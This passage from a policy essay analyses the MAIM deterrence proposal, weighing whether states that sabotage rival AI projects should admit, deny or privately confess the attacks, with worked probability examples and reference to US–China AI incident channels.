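Silence would do little to prevent retaliation if the attacker had destroyed the target's main data centers, killed its researchers or overtaken it in the race, or if the target's government had committed itself to respond. Wildeford and Delaney suggest, as a risky alternative to accepting MAIM, that the United States could promise massive retaliation for any such attack. Leaders who then held back would visibly be breaking their word, whether or not the attacker had admitted anything.

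### Whether the threat needs a known attacker

Under nuclear deterrence, each side can see who has attacked it and can retaliate with devastating force. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI sabotage would be as easy to trace, since advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard, because MAIM relies on stopping a project rather than punishing it afterwards. They argue that a developer that expects sabotage may be deterred without knowing who would carry it out.

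Wildeford and Delaney also argue that a state might not dare to carry out its threat, because the target could threaten something worse. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The two objections are in tension, because a saboteur has less reason to fear retaliation if nobody can trace the sabotage.

A third objection comes from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) for RAND, an American research organization. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its argument that halting an AI program would leave a state about as badly off as having a rival sabotage it. The state might therefore continue and hope the sabotage fails. Suppose success is worth 100, continuing uses resources worth 10 whatever happens, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. Continuing is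 then worth 100 × (1 − *s*) − 10, compared with 0 for halting, so the state does better by continuing if *s* is below 90 percent. Deterrence would require almost certain sabotage or some further penalty.

Completely hidden sabotage makes this problem worse, because engineers who blame faulty chips won't raise their estimate of *s*.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the most dangerous research. Other states could gradually increase the pressure to show their alarm, and if all other communication failed, early attacks would "act as a message that a line has been crossed". But an attack can send that message only if the target knows it was attacked and has a fair idea who did it.

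MAIM is therefore easier to reconcile with implausible deniability than with plausible deniability. The target needs to know it was sabotaged, so the attacker can't pass the damage off as bad luck, but the attacker doesn't have to confess.

### Declaring the policy but not the attacks

A state could announce that it will sabotage certain AI projects and then refuse to discuss any particular attack. Israel did something similar in Syria, where it warned publicly against weapons transfers to Hezbollah but left most of its strikes unclaimed. So a known policy can coexist with unadmitted attacks, at least against a weak target, but Syria is only a loose analogy for China or the United States.

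A declared policy would also reduce some of the benefit of silence, because newspapers would quote the threat when covering any suspicious failure. If this raised the pressure from 5 to 7, then with drawbacks of 20 the target would hold back only at stakes up to 13, instead of 15. The attacker would also have little legal protection. The UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, and a standing threat to wreck AI projects could turn "no comment" into a partial admission, as happened to President Reagan in the Nicaragua case.

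The policy could still be worth announcing if doing so made enough attacks unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness about the policy's limits, noting that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response and that nobody has taken down its power grid. This is weak evidence, because a rival may not have wanted to cause a blackout in peacetime, and American threats did not keep Volt Typhoon out of the grid.

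### What the target should stop doing

An attack without an explanation leaves the target to work out what provoked it. MIRI describes a clearly communicated red line as one of the basic conditions of deterrence, because the other side has to know which action will trigger a response. When Israel bombed the reactor at al-Kibar, Syria could hardly misunderstand the reason, because the building had only one purpose.

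An attacker who disables a large data center, which has many purposes, may be objecting to a particular training run, AI research in general, military work, or something unrelated, such as arms sales to Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI only assists people. But a developer could hand over its research to AI gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem", because no single step looks like the moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can clarify their limits through continuing talks.

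An attacker could try to explain itself through its choice of targets. It might disrupt three runs that used autonomous research and leave every ordinary run alone. An attentive rival could spot the pattern, but only after three attacks, each of which would give it another reason to retaliate.

Stating the red line beforehand is safer, provided it is specific. Hezbollah and its suppliers knew from Israel's warning about weapons transfers what to avoid, so Israel did not have to explain each strike. But carrying out an attack after a specific warning comes close to acknowledging it. A vague warning preserves more deniability but leaves the target less sure how to avoid the next attack.

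The attacker then has to find out whether the target has complied. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforcing a Cold War missile treaty measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system might do. A state that denies the sabotage also can't easily ask to inspect the results.

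### Accidents and other people's attacks

Both sides may misread what they see. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments may not be able to track a rival's progress well enough to know when to intervene. They can count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm, as American officials apparently did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Arnold also imagines the opposite mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence, and activates its plans for sabotage.

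Silence would make such a mistake harder to correct. If Washington had made its accusation openly, Beijing could have offered evidence about the cloud service. A state that is sabotaged without explanation doesn't know which suspicion it needs to answer. It may conclude that its rival wants to cripple its whole economy, and start the secret military project the rival had feared.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to conflict, but they attribute this danger to the race itself and argue that MAIM would reduce it through talks and verification. That is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it is less convincing as a defense of unacknowledged attacks, which add to the confusion.

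The target can make the opposite error and mistake an accident for sabotage. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another, small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw. Large training runs break down often, which is good evidence that AI developers' systems have plenty of small faults. It is only a conjecture that a disaster in one of these systems would start an international crisis.

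A declared policy of sabotage would make that crisis more likely. Suppose a rival's announcement leads officials to raise their estimate of the share of major failures caused by sabotage from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Engineers investigating a failure then find a clue, such as an unexplained login, that is 10 times as common after sabotage as after an accident. The clue would raise the estimated chance of sabotage to about 53 percent, compared with about 9 percent under the old assumption.

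A rival wrongly suspected of sabotage would have trouble clearing its name. If it normally refuses to discuss such incidents, denying this one would make its next refusal look like an admission. Others also couldn't tell that the denial was true if the rival normally denies everything. Russia had this problem over Nord Stream, if the German investigators are right about who sabotaged the pipelines.

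A third state could exploit the confusion. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might resort to war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models. Such a country might prefer to sabotage an American project and let Washington blame China. It would have good reason to stay silent, and China's record of hacking would make the false accusation easy to believe. This is speculation, but the experiments on blame give some reason to worry, because people whose own country had been attacked were quicker than outsiders to blame the obvious suspect.

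The one real advantage of silence here is that the target can wait a few weeks while its engineers repeat parts of the training and look for tampering. But in a very fast race, it might not feel able to wait. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks autonomous AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a government might have to choose between retaliating on poor evidence and losing its chance to catch up.

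### Admitting it in private

An attacker could deny its role in public but admit it privately to the target's leaders. It could then tell them what it wanted them to stop doing and promise not to attack again if they complied, while sparing them most of the publicity. Chinese officials may have tried something like this at the Geneva meeting in 2024, although the Americans there found the message alarming.

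Washington and Beijing have since agreed to set up a channel that might carry such messages. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

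*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The channel itself seems narrower. Each government would promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Bessent gave no starting date. A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

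As described, the channel would not require anyone to admit sabotage. If China disabled an American data center, the incident would involve an American model, so the United States, as the victim, would have to report it. The channel could be more useful after an accident. An American official might tell Beijing that a model had malfunctioned and that the United States did not suspect an attack, which would at least stop China from preparing for retaliation. But the message would also reveal to a rival that an important project was in trouble, so officials might hesitate to send it.

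Either government could also use the channel to ask, "Was this you?" The answer would be worth little from a state that always said no. Suppose the target thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival was responsible. If the rival privately admits 7 in 10 of the attacks it carries out, a denial lowers that chance to

0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 23 percent.

If the rival never admits anything, the chance stays at 50 percent. A state that sometimes confesses in private is therefore easier to believe when it is innocent.

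The attacker also takes a considerable risk each time it admits sabotage privately. The target could publish the confession or use it to persuade doubtful allies, and its officials might leak it, as American officials did after Geneva. The target's leaders, if they had been content to treat the attack as a technical fault, would have to explain to their advisers why they were doing nothing about a proven attack. A private admission therefore makes most sense when the target already knows who was responsible and the attacker has something to offer, such as a pause in its own project.
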